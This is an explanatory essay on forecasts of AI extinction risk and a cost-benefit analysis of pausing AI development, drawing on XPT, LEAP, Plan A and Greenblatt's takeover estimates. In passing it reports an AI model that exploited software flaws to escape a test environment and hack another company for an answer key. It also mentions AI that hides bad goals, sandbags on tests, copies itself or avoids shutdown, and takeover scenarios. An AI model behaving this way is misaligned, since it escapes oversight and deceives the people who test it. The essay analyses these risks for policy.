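Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody could tell from a track record whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. For an event with a true probability $p$ below 1%, the better forecaster's average advantage under the logarithmic scoring rule is

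$$p\ln\frac{p}{0.01} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{0.99}.$$

The better forecaster's expected advantage on a question is never more than about 0.01, while luck moves the score on a single question by about 0.3. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the forecasters' scores differ on only one question in a hundred. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the better forecaster would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of getting the better score.

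But they assume that the two people forecast different events. If both answered the same questions, their luck would mostly cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough. If every question also concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. So exaggeration of small risks is detectable in principle, but nobody has 1,000 resolved questions that resemble extinction by AI, and skill at forecasting other rare events might not carry over.

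Researchers who study superforecasters largely accept this limit. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) write that the superforecasting program never aimed to assess tail risks, because it needed questions with quick answers. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with producing usable forecasts of existential risk, because feedback is slow and good proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

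The tournament rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, so that it could score them without waiting for the outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute found that those who did this best also gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. But this measures how well people understand other forecasters, which doesn't require knowing much about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor add that participants in a future tournament could score well by copying the median forecasts, which are now public.

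They also suspect that scoring rules raise estimates, because a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score. An unsure forecaster does best by reporting the mean of their range, which can be well above the median. But the mean is the right figure for calculating expected harm, as in the two-step example above, so raising an estimate from the median to the mean isn't an error.

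The tournament's short-term questions do provide some evidence. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that on four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. Their biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

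The experts understood AI progress better, but that doesn't show they are more likely to be right about extinction. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both expected too much progress in green technology, and individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that assumed nothing would change. Participants' short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks, so you couldn't choose between extinction estimates by looking at who forecast more accurately.

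### Accuracy about capabilities and accuracy about deaths

Forecasters have kept underestimating AI since then. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In August 2025 Todd, more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It had scored 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

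Some forecasts were much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey that asked people to predict benchmark scores at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where AI scored 82% and the median forecast was 62%. People seem to forecast reasonably well a year ahead and worse over longer periods, although Todd's examples include misses at both ranges.

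None of this tests anyone's forecast of deaths. A probability of catastrophe combines how capable AI becomes with what happens at each level of capability:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = \sum_k P(\text{capability } k)\,P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{capability } k).$$

Benchmark results test only the first factor. The second can behave very differently. For example, Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and they were right, even though AI became far more capable than they expected.

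LEAP's figures suggest how much a mistake about capabilities matters. Its median expert put the chance of losing a tenth of humanity to AI by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. If those were the only two possibilities, a 20% chance of rapid progress would imply an overall risk of 1.8%, and a 60% chance would imply 3.4%. Assuming 20% when 60% is right would therefore understate the risk by almost half, which is a serious error but a small one compared with the 100-fold disagreements described above.

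This calculation needs a probability of rapid progress, but LEAP's first surveys instead asked experts what percentage of the panel would say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario was the closest match. The average answer was 23%, and when the institute published the results in 2025, its report described this as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. Readers pointed out that these are different things, just as expecting a candidate to win 55% of the vote is different from giving them a 55% chance of winning. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" should have given the same answer as one who saw a 23% chance that everybody would choose it. The institute corrected the report.

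### Two groups that argued and stayed apart

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people disagree so much because they haven't heard one another's arguments. The 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed strongly about AI. The "concerned" group was 11 experts recommended by staff at the funder Open Philanthropy and members of the effective altruism community. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. For eight weeks, both groups read, argued online and talked on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

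Among concerned participants, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end. Among skeptics, it rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said that something other than the arguments had changed their minds.

Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Different expectations about the next few years don't explain much of it either. The participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer to one of the top questions would narrow the gap by about 5%, or roughly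 one percentage point.

The skeptics and the concerned participants also agreed that powerful AI is likely. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Yet their probabilities of catastrophe differed by a factor of about 170. This is strong evidence that a good record of forecasting capabilities can't settle the dispute about deaths.

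The two groups disagreed partly about timing. The skeptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future around 2045, and the skeptics expected this around 2450. The groups also started from different worldviews. The skeptics assumed that big changes usually come slowly. The concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out after humans arrived, and was more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps.

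The institute chose participants because they disagreed, so the experiment can't show how far apart AI experts in general are. But it suggests that more discussion is unlikely to produce one agreed number in time for a policy decision. The questions due to resolve in 2030 will help, but even the people who wrote them don't expect them to help much.

### How the wording changes the answer

The skeptics and the concerned group kept to their estimates, but many people have no settled estimate, and their answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the tournament's organizers surveyed 912 college graduates, the median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction by AI. In a follow-up, the organizers first gave people examples of unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The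 medians were then 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction by AI.

For 8.2 billion people, a 2% chance of extinction means 164 million expected deaths. A chance of 1 in 30 million means about 270.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, attributes the drop to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever numbers are already in mind. The examples of lightning and lotteries make people think of one in a million, but percentages also anchor people, because in everyday life they usually fall between 1 and 100. So you can't treat either answer as unbiased. The experiment changed both the format and the examples at once, so it can't show which mattered more.

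*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post by the institute, describes how people usually treat very small probabilities as zero but give them too much weight once asked about them. titotal adds that modesty can also mislead. Someone who knows nothing about supervolcanoes might think it overconfident to put the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years below 5%, but the best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

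An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, speaking personally, was surprised by the size of the effect of wording but expected it to be smaller in the tournament, because most experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That's plausible, but the public's answer fell by a factor of 600,000, so the effect could be far smaller for superforecasters and still matter. If different wording lowered their 0.38% only a hundredfold, expected deaths would fall from 31 million to about 310,000. The public's figures, at least, should carry almost no weight in policy decisions.

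### Belief and Plausibility

A probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes reporting the evidence separately. Suppose you have seen three faces of a fair six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from 1 in 6 to 4 in 6, depending on the three faces you haven't seen.

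You have seen a star on one of the six faces, so the evidence supports a star to degree 1/6, which Lohn calls the Belief. Two other faces are blank, so at most four could have stars, and the Plausibility is 4/6. If you assume the hidden faces resemble the ones you've seen, the probability is 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from the three faces you haven't seen.

For AI, Lohn would have experts divide their confidence into certainty that a catastrophe will happen ($C$), certainty that it won't ($N$) and ignorance ($I$), adding up to 1. Then

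$$\text{Belief} = C, \qquad \text{Plausibility} = 1 - N, \qquad \text{probability} = \frac{C}{C+N}.$$

| Case | C, N, I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die | 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 17% | 67% | 33% |
| An expert with no ignorance | 0.25, 0.75, 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| An expert with almost total ignorance | 0.001, 0.003, 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |
| A possible skeptic | 0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5 | 0.05% | 50% | 0.1% |
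| A possible concerned expert | 0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998 | 0.05% | 99.9% | 25% |

The experts in the second and third rows both give a 25% probability of catastrophe. The first has all the relevant evidence, and three-quarters of it points away from catastrophe. The second has almost no evidence, but what there is splits in the same proportion. A small discovery would therefore change the second expert's estimate much more. Shifting 0.001 from $N$ to $C$ would raise the first expert's probability to 25.1%, while shifting 0.001 from ignorance to $C$ would raise the second's to 40%.

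The last two rows use the probabilities that the skeptical and concerned groups gave at the start of their eight weeks. Lohn invented the rest of the figures to show that the two groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe. In that case they would disagree only about how strong the evidence *against* it is and how much they don't know. Nobody asked the participants, so we can't tell whether this explains their disagreement.

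The formula for probability ignores $I$, but you could instead split the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe. The die would then have a 42% chance of showing a star, and the almost totally ignorant expert would say 50%. Converting evidence into a probability always requires an assumption about how to treat ignorance, and people who give a single number rarely say which one they used.

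Combining experts' estimates raises further problems. Suppose one expert assigns 15% to catastrophe and another assigns 20%. If both assign the rest to ignorance, their combined Belief in catastrophe is $1 - 0.85 \times 0.80$, or 32%, and the Plausibility is 100%. If both instead assign the rest to no catastrophe, they agree on catastrophe with weight 0.03, agree on no catastrophe with weight 0.68, and contradict each other with weight 0.29. Dempster's rule discards the contradictions and rescales the rest, so Belief and Plausibility are both 4.2%. Yager's rule treats the contradictions as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

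The 4.2% looks odd because it is far below either expert's estimate. It makes sense only if the two have independent evidence, so that each adds new reasons to doubt a catastrophe, but AI experts mostly read the same research. When experts share evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which works much like an average and would give about 17%. Lohn concedes that the rules can produce strange and conflicting results, and that Belief and Plausibility are also attempts to "quantify the unknowable". The method is mainly useful for getting experts to say what they know. Lohn would still ask them for a probability, but would also ask separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and against one.

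### Choosing with a range of probabilities

You can also admit ignorance by giving a range, such as 0.12% to 20%, the two groups' final estimates. But to act on a range, you need a decision rule. Suppose a safeguard would completely remove the risk of catastrophe, and you measure its drawbacks by the chance of catastrophe that would be equally bad. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, drawbacks of 1% are as bad as losing 82 million lives.

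One rule is to adopt the safeguard only if every probability in the range favors it, and to reject it only if every probability counts against it. A more cautious rule is to compare the worst case without the safeguard, a 20% risk, to the worst case with it, which is the safeguard's cost. You could also minimize your largest possible regret, which is the most your choice could fall short of the better option. Or you could use one probability from the range, such as 1.5%, its midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

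| Cost of the safeguard | Every probability must agree | Worst case | Smallest regret | Use 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt |
| 1% | No verdict | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt |
| 5% | No verdict | Adopt | Adopt | Reject |
| 12% | No verdict | Adopt | Reject | Reject |
| 25% | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |

The forecasts are good enough to guide policy in the top and bottom rows, however much the forecasters disagree. A safeguard that removes the danger is worth having by the skeptics' own estimate if it loses fewer than about 10 million lives, and isn't worth having even by the concerned group's estimate if it loses more than 1.6 billion. Between those limits, the choice of rule matters as much as the forecasts. A wider range of forecasts would put more safeguards in dispute. With the public's 1 in 30 million as the lower end, the dispute would cover every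 safeguard that loses between about 270 lives and 1.6 billion lives.

The worst-case rule can reject a safeguard when the safeguard's own cost is uncertain. The example treats that cost as known, but if it could be anywhere from 1% to 25%, its worst case would be worse than the 20% risk of doing nothing, and the rule would reject the safeguard. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that restrictions would increase existential risk, and that increase would count toward the safeguard's worst case. The result then depends on which of the two upper limits is higher, and those limits are the numbers with the least evidence behind them. Whether governments should still lean toward caution when extinction is possible is partly an ethical question.

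Lohn's measures have a similar problem if you treat them as the ends of a range, which Lohn warns isn't always legitimate. For the almost totally ignorant expert, the range would run from 0.1% to 99.7%. The worst-case rule would then justify spending nearly any amount on a safeguard, while the rule that every probability must agree would give no verdict on most safeguards. A single probability of 25% does give a verdict, and it is the same for both experts if you must choose today and care only about expected harm. But it doesn't show how easily new evidence could change the estimate. Funding research before deciding makes much more sense when a little evidence could move the estimate from 25% to 40%.

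Officials who refuse to use numbers can't compare a safeguard's cost with its benefit, but they still have to adopt or reject it. If they reject one that would remove the whole risk for 1% of what the disaster would cost, they act as though the risk were below 1%, unless they object that the government has no right to impose it. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice works best for measures with other benefits, such as protecting hospitals against cyberattacks, which is useful whoever the attacker is. It helps much less with expensive measures that are valuable only if the danger is real.

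## How do you tell whether a pause would reduce expected harm by more than it costs?

The imaginary safeguard in the last comparison removed the whole risk. A pause, meaning a temporary, enforced halt to making the most advanced AI systems more capable, might remove part of the risk, leave it unchanged or make it worse. So you can't tell whether to pause from the size of the risk alone. If AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone and would still have a 50% chance after a pause, the pause saves no lives in the end, and people go without any benefits that more capable AI would have brought in the meantime. If the chance is only 0.38%, the superforecasters' figure, and a pause would lower it to 0.33%, the pause saves 4.1 million expected lives, which makes it worthwhile if people give up little for it.

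### Comparing two distributions

To judge a pause, you need one severity distribution for the world without it and another for the world with it. Let $p_i$ be the probability of a death toll $x_i$ without the pause and $q_i$ the probability with it, and let $C$ be the number of deaths AI would have prevented if nobody had delayed it. Then

$$\text{net lives saved} = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\,x_i - C.$$

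The sum is the area between the two exceedance curves, counted as negative wherever the pause raises the curve. Suppose a pause lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points but raises the chance of a disaster that kills 10 million people by 5 points. The lower chance of extinction saves 8.2 million expected lives and the higher chance of disaster loses 500,000, so the pause saves a net 7.7 million expected lives before you subtract $C$.

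Advocates of a halt usually focus on the most severe harms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that humanity could probably survive other AI catastrophes, such as AI-assisted police states, and that the greater danger is AI capable of permanently disempowering humanity, which could plausibly lead to extinction. On that view, nearly all the value of a halt comes from how much it changes the probability that AI permanently disempowers humanity.

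### The break-even reduction for a one-year delay

If a pause changes only the probability of extinction, it saves more lives than it costs when it lowers that probability by more than

$$\Delta p^* = \frac{C}{8.2\text{ billion}}.$$

This is the break-even reduction. It counts only people alive today. Anyone who also counts future generations will need a much smaller cut.

One source for $C$ is the tenth LEAP survey, from June and July 2026, which asked the panel about the benefits of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that about 2.5 million people died of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2023. For 2050, the median expert expects 1.65 million deaths from these diseases if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid, a gap of about 1.1 million a year. A one-year delay would push each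 year's gains into the following year, so by any later date about one year's gains would be missing. If those gains are 1.1 million lives, the pause has to cut extinction risk by 0.013 percentage points, or about 1 chance in 7,500.

At the other extreme, AI might have prevented every death during the year lost to the pause. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, so the pause would then have to cut extinction risk by 0.76 percentage points to offset those deaths.

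| What a one-year delay forgoes | Lives | Cut needed in the chance of extinction | Cut needed in the chance of losing a tenth of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap for three diseases | 1.1 million | 0.013 points | 0.13 points |
| A tenth of all deaths | 6.2 million | 0.076 points | 0.76 points |
| All deaths | 62 million | 0.76 points | 7.6 points |

The size of the risk still matters, because a pause can't remove more risk than there is. A superforecaster who puts the probability of extinction at 0.38% and believes that AI would promptly abolish death should reject the one-year pause even if it removed all the extinction risk. Someone who puts the probability at 3% should accept the pause if it removes about a quarter of the risk, and someone who puts it at 50% should accept it if it removes about 1/66 of the risk.

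Neither extreme is a realistic estimate of $C$. The lower one covers only three diseases, although the same experts expect American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 with rapid progress and 85 with slow. The upper one assumes AI would prevent every car crash and murder. A halt to new capabilities would also leave existing AI in use. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AI Futures Project writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI, argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that even AI frozen at today's level would transform the world over 20 years about as much as the internet did. Governments could also keep building clinics during a pause. Many LEAP forecasters doubted that treatments discovered by AI would do much about the three diseases in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep the death toll high.

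LEAP's figures also allow a rough comparison of slow and rapid progress using one panel's views. In the earlier calculation from its median forecasts, slow progress led to 161–279 million fewer expected deaths from AI disasters by 2050. If the gap in deaths from the three diseases grew steadily from zero in 2030 to 1.1 million a year in 2050, rapid progress would save about 11 million lives over the same period. To make up for the extra expected deaths from disasters, rapid progress would have to save an average of 8 to 14 million lives a year across all its benefits, or prevent 13–23% of all deaths. That is conceivable, but far more than the panel's forecasts for these diseases suggest.

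You can't treat the difference as the effect of a pause, though. The Forecasting Research Institute says only that asking about different scenarios partially identifies the extra risk from rapid progress. Forecasters who imagined slow progress may have pictured engineers running into technical obstacles, which would hold back every country. A treaty might not hold back every country, and progress could speed up again when it ended.

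### The benefits have a distribution too

The median can mislead about benefits just as it does about harm. LEAP's median expert expects advanced economies to grow 5% a year in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, but also gives a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. Suppose the number of deaths AI could prevent each year is similarly uncertain, with a 90% chance of 1.1 million and a 10% chance of 62 million. The mean is 7.2 million, so the break-even reduction is 0.088 points, more than six times what the median implies.

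Lost output can also be converted into deaths. If a life is valued at $10 million, losing $10 trillion of output is equivalent to a million deaths, which adds 0.012 points to the break-even reduction. At $1 million a life, it adds 0.12 points. Some benefits may also be smaller than the growth figures suggest. The panel expects average life satisfaction worldwide to rise only from 5.44 out of 10 in 2025 to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040 in most scenarios. Some forecasters thought AI could leave people without a sense of purpose.

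The largest benefits and the largest dangers probably occur in the same futures, since both require very capable AI. It would therefore be a mistake to combine the extinction risk of AI that can outwit everyone with the medical benefits of a good chatbot, or the reverse. The medical benefits also depend on people surviving, so someone who puts extinction at 50% should count only half of the 62 million, which lowers the break-even reduction from 0.76 points to 0.38.

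The break-even reduction changes again if we count life-years instead of lives. If people alive today have 40 years left on average, extinction would mean losing 328 billion life-years. If AI would have given each of the 62 million people ten more years, a one-year delay loses 620 million life-years, and the break-even reduction falls to 0.19 points. For the three diseases, the break-even reduction rises slightly, to 0.017 points, if each person saved would have lived another 50 years. But if AI would cure aging and let people live for a thousand years, extinction would take those years away from everybody, and the figure for all deaths returns to 0.76 points.

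Counting life-years also gives some value to a pause that only postpones a disaster. If AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone and a pause delays that by a year without making it less likely, people gain 4.1 billion expected life-years, far more than the 620 million they lose at ten years each. If the chance is 0.38%, they gain only 31 million.

### What the extra time would buy

The main argument for a pause is that researchers need more time to learn how to make AI safe. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, called for delaying superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people, until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). The group offers *AI 2040* as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the delay. The plan, called Plan A, is mostly a slowdown under a deal between the US and China, but Kokotajlo says it includes two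 actual pauses, one of about six months in 2029 and another in the late 2030s.

Kokotajlo thinks companies racing one another will more likely than not lose control of their AI, and puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even with Plan A. Losing control and total catastrophe aren't quite the same event, but the gap between the two estimates is many times larger than any break-even reduction above, even the one for a ten-year delay.

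The reason given for the gap is that ordinary trial and error may fail. A capable AI could hide bad goals until nobody could stop it, so a company that fixed every problem it noticed might still miss this one. Researchers may have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence, sometimes to restart a training run with a different design. Safer methods may also need more computing power and therefore more time. Kokotajlo doubts that people alone could solve the problem in a decade, but thinks it plausible that a huge number of trustworthy AIs, doing research at a hundred times human speed, could solve it in a few years.

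Greenblatt (2025) estimates in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* that the chance of an AI takeover is 7% with a strong international agreement that buys about ten years, 45% if only a small team inside a company works on the danger, and 75% if almost nobody does. Moving from the small team to the agreement would therefore cut takeover risk by 38 percentage points. If a takeover kills about half of humanity, as Greenblatt estimates elsewhere, that reduction would save about 1.6 billion lives in expectation. Ten years of delay would lose 620 million lives even if AI could have prevented every death from the start.

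But governments able to negotiate such an agreement would probably handle AI more carefully even without the ten-year delay. The 38 points therefore measure the difference between a world where people take the danger seriously and one where they mostly don't, and the delay accounts for only part of that difference.

The time gained by a pause can also be wasted. The AI Futures Project has run about 100 tabletop exercises in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. In roughly two of them, governments cut computing power so severely that few people could work with advanced AI, and safety research had hardly advanced after a couple of years. A new US administration then dropped the limits, and companies rushed to build superintelligence, which took over. The ten or so games that began with an informal deal between the US and China still went much better on average than the others.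 The games are weak evidence about the real odds, because the person playing the AI often decides whether it is dangerous, but they are a good way to find out how a plan could fail.

*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (Zvi, 2026) quotes a sharper doubt from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects people working on the problem with AI to settle on wrong answers. Soares would prefer to shut down advanced AI development altogether, and thinks the best hope for Plan A is that it produces evidence that persuades leaders to do so.

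Even if research works, each extra year may help less than the one before. Suppose extinction risk starts at 10% and every year of research removes a fifth of what remains. The first year removes 2 percentage points, the fifth 0.82 and the sixth 0.66. If a year's delay does as much harm as 0.76 points of extinction risk, the pause should end after five years. If it does as much harm as 0.013 points, the pause should last 23 years. People who agree about the danger and the research may therefore still want pauses of very different lengths if they disagree about what AI would do for medicine.

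### Warnings and conditional pauses

Some people would rather let companies keep developing AI until it shows dangerous abilities. They argue that small failures would reveal problems while they were still survivable, and governments could then respond with better protections. An OpenAI model has already exploited previously unknown software flaws to break out of a test environment and hack another company, Hugging Face, in search of an answer key.

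Judged only by expected deaths, such warnings are very valuable. If an accident that killed 1,000 people led to protections that lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 8.2 million, it would save more expected lives than the accident took. A pause that prevented both the accident and the protections could leave people worse off. This doesn't justify letting people die in a preventable accident, especially since governments can learn from near misses and tests. A warning also doesn't guarantee a timely response. In the tabletop exercises, leaders often ignored the danger until something happened like an AI escaping from a data center. They then cooperated to shut everything down, but usually too late.

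A conditional pause is meant to respond to warning signs before a disaster happens. Governments would agree in advance on tests for dangerous abilities, such as an AI copying itself to other computers, and a company whose model failed would have to stop until it could show that the model was safe. Researchers could study more capable systems before the halt, and more people might support a rule against building dangerous AI than a ban on all progress.

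Pausing only when tests find danger can also lead to much smaller losses than always pausing. Suppose AI is dangerous in one out of five possible futures, and a one-year pause in those futures would lower extinction risk by 2 percentage points. Pausing in every future would then lower the risk by 0.4 points on average, which isn't worth it if the losses from delay are equivalent to 0.76 points. With perfect tests, governments would pause only in the dangerous futures and get the same 0.4-point reduction, with an average loss of about 0.15 points.

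If the tests missed half of the dangerous futures, the benefit and the cost would both halve. The pause would still be worthwhile, but half of the avoidable danger would remain. Kokotajlo's worry about hidden failures applies here, because an AI that recognized a test could deliberately do badly on it. An unconditional pause doesn't depend on catching the AI in time.

### Rivals and sudden jumps

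A pause that binds only careful developers could let a careless one take the lead. Suppose the leading company would create a 10% risk of extinction if it built superintelligence first, and its rival would create a 30% risk. If the leader has a 90% chance of being first without a pause, the overall risk is 12%. If a pause halves the leader's risk to 5% but raises the rival's chance of being first to 40%, the overall risk rises to 15%. In this example, the pause reduces the risk only if the rival's chance stays below 28%.

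Several critics quoted by Zvi think neither the US nor China would accept a deal. Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate its own companies before inviting China to do the same. China would catch up slightly, but it would also slow down, because much of its progress builds on American work. Under a deal, inspectors would monitor data centers in both countries. According to Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the plan's designers estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach runaway progress. If they are right, hidden projects would pose little danger during a pause of a few years but a lot during one of several decades.

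Capabilities could also jump dangerously when the pause ends. If companies keep building data centers but can't use them to train better AI, they can train it much faster once the limits end. Kokotajlo thinks they might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power by then. Zvi mentions that the AI researcher Tom Davidson calls this build-up "dry tinder". Plan A proposes making new data centers easy to destroy if the deal collapses, for instance by having China build in Canada and the US in Mongolia. Governments could instead ban new data centers and allow better algorithms, but nobody could undo the algorithmic progress.

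If $r_0$ is the risk without a pause, $r_1$ the risk if the pause lasts as planned and $r_2$ the higher risk if it collapses, the pause lowers the overall risk only if its chance of collapse is below

$$\frac{r_0 - r_1}{r_2 - r_1}.$$

Someone who puts these risks at 50%, 15% and 60% should accept up to a 78% chance of collapse, while someone who puts them at 10%, 5% and 30% should accept no more than 20%. People who think the present course is fairly safe therefore have good reason to worry about dry tinder, even if they agree that a lasting pause would help. Kokotajlo expects that a failed deal would leave the world no worse off than no deal, because researchers would have learned something during the pause. On that assumption $r_2$ is no higher than $r_0$, so a collapse would not add to the danger.

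### A pause that doesn't end

Barnett (2023) argues in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that a temporary halt could become permanent. A 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests led to a treaty ban in 1963, and Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power, which was meant to last three months, became part of a complete phase-out. However, scientists quickly lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research. Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance of legal restrictions that have no fixed end date and delay advanced AI by more than ten years.

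An AI pause might be especially hard to end. If companies had to prove that a system wasn't hiding its intentions, Barnett doubts they could do so even after decades. Fear of a sudden jump in capabilities when the pause ends would also give governments a reason to keep extending it, which would make the eventual jump larger. And people worried about their jobs might defend the pause for reasons unrelated to safety.

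Suppose a one-year pause has a 10% to 50% chance of lasting ten years. The expected delay is then between 1.9 and 5.5 years. If each year of delay does as much harm as 0.76 percentage points of extinction risk, the reduction in extinction risk needed to break even rises to between 1.4 and 4.2 points. At 0.013 points a year, it stays below 0.08. A longer delay may also reduce the risk further, which would offset some of the harm, but a government that plans for only one year is underestimating how long the pause might last.

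Barnett's strongest objection is that a pause could become hard to enforce. The price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years, and by one estimate, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for image recognition about every nine months. If both trends continued for a decade, training an AI to a given level would become more than 100,000 times cheaper. Preventing everyone from doing so might then require a world government with intrusive surveillance, and that government's practices could outlast the pause. Barnett would accept such a government if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but didn't think the evidence came close to showing that, and preferred measures such as licenses and compulsory liability insurance.

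Some readers replied that governments would sooner abandon a pause than build a global police state, so a failed pause is more likely. Others wanted a pause that would allow safe systems as researchers learn to recognize them. Governments could also slow the fall in training costs by restricting research on chips and algorithms, though Barnett considers policing research a threat to freedom. Barnett was unsure whether a brief pause would do more good than harm, so the argument is mainly about how a pause should end. Alexander shares the concern about cheaper training and concludes that any deal should achieve its purpose within a few decades.

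### Other dangers during the delay

Advanced AI might help prevent nuclear war or engineered pandemics, so a pause could leave people exposed to them for longer. Alexander expects the risk from AI to fall during a delay while these other risks grow, until further waiting does more harm than good. Alexander thinks that point is decades rather than centuries away.

This loss seems modest, judging by LEAP's figures. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert sees a 15% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100, of which about 5 points come from causes other than AI. The answers for slow progress also imply roughly 5% from other causes, so the panel doesn't seem to expect rapid progress to make the world much safer from them. If it did remove those dangers completely, a year's delay would mean one more year of exposure to them. A 5% risk spread evenly over the years to 2100 is about 0.07% a year,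 so if each catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity, the delay would result in about 550,000 expected deaths. That would add 0.007 points to the break-even reduction, about half as much as the three diseases do.

### Finding the threshold first

In probabilistic risk assessment, a sensible analyst first works out the probability at which the decision would change, and only then argues about what the probability is. If every plausible estimate lies on the same side of that threshold, a more precise estimate won't change the decision. Otherwise, the analyst can break the question into parts and study the ones that could move the estimate across the threshold.

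For a pause that removes a share $s$ of the extinction risk, the threshold is the break-even reduction divided by $s$.

| Share of extinction risk that a one-year pause removes | Pause if the risk is above (1.1 million lives forgone) | Pause if the risk is above (62 million lives forgone) |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.03% | 1.5% |
| A tenth | 0.13% | 7.6% |
| A hundredth | 1.3% | 76% |

The superforecasters' estimate of the probability of extinction, 0.38%, is about an eighth of the AI experts' 3%, but the two lead to different decisions in only two of the six cases, where the threshold is 1.3% or 1.5%. If a pause would remove a tenth of the risk, it is justified under both estimates when it would forgo saving 1.1 million lives, and under neither when it would forgo saving 62 million. In both of those situations, the two groups would do better to study how much a pause would achieve and what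 it would delay than to spend another month estimating the probability of extinction.

The share of the risk that a pause would remove deserves more attention than it usually gets. Someone who thinks a pause would halve the risk has a threshold fifty times lower than someone who thinks it would remove a hundredth, even if they agree on everything else. In *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests that people name the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction, instead of trading probabilities of doom. This focuses discussion on what a policy would change, but it leaves out the policy's cost and any policy that only reduces the danger. A pause that lowered extinction risk from 10% to 8% wouldn't meet Yudkowsky's standard, yet it would save 164 million lives in expectation.

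## What do published cost-benefit models of slowing AI conclude?

The break-even reduction shows whether a particular pause is worthwhile, but not how long a pause should last or how much risk people should accept in return for wealth and longer lives. Economists and philosophers have built models to answer those questions. The models' conclusions range from shutting AI down immediately to launching superintelligence even when it is more likely than not to kill everyone. The arithmetic is similar, so they differ mostly because of assumptions about how AI would benefit people and how fast safety research would reduce the danger.

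### Trading extinction risk for wealth
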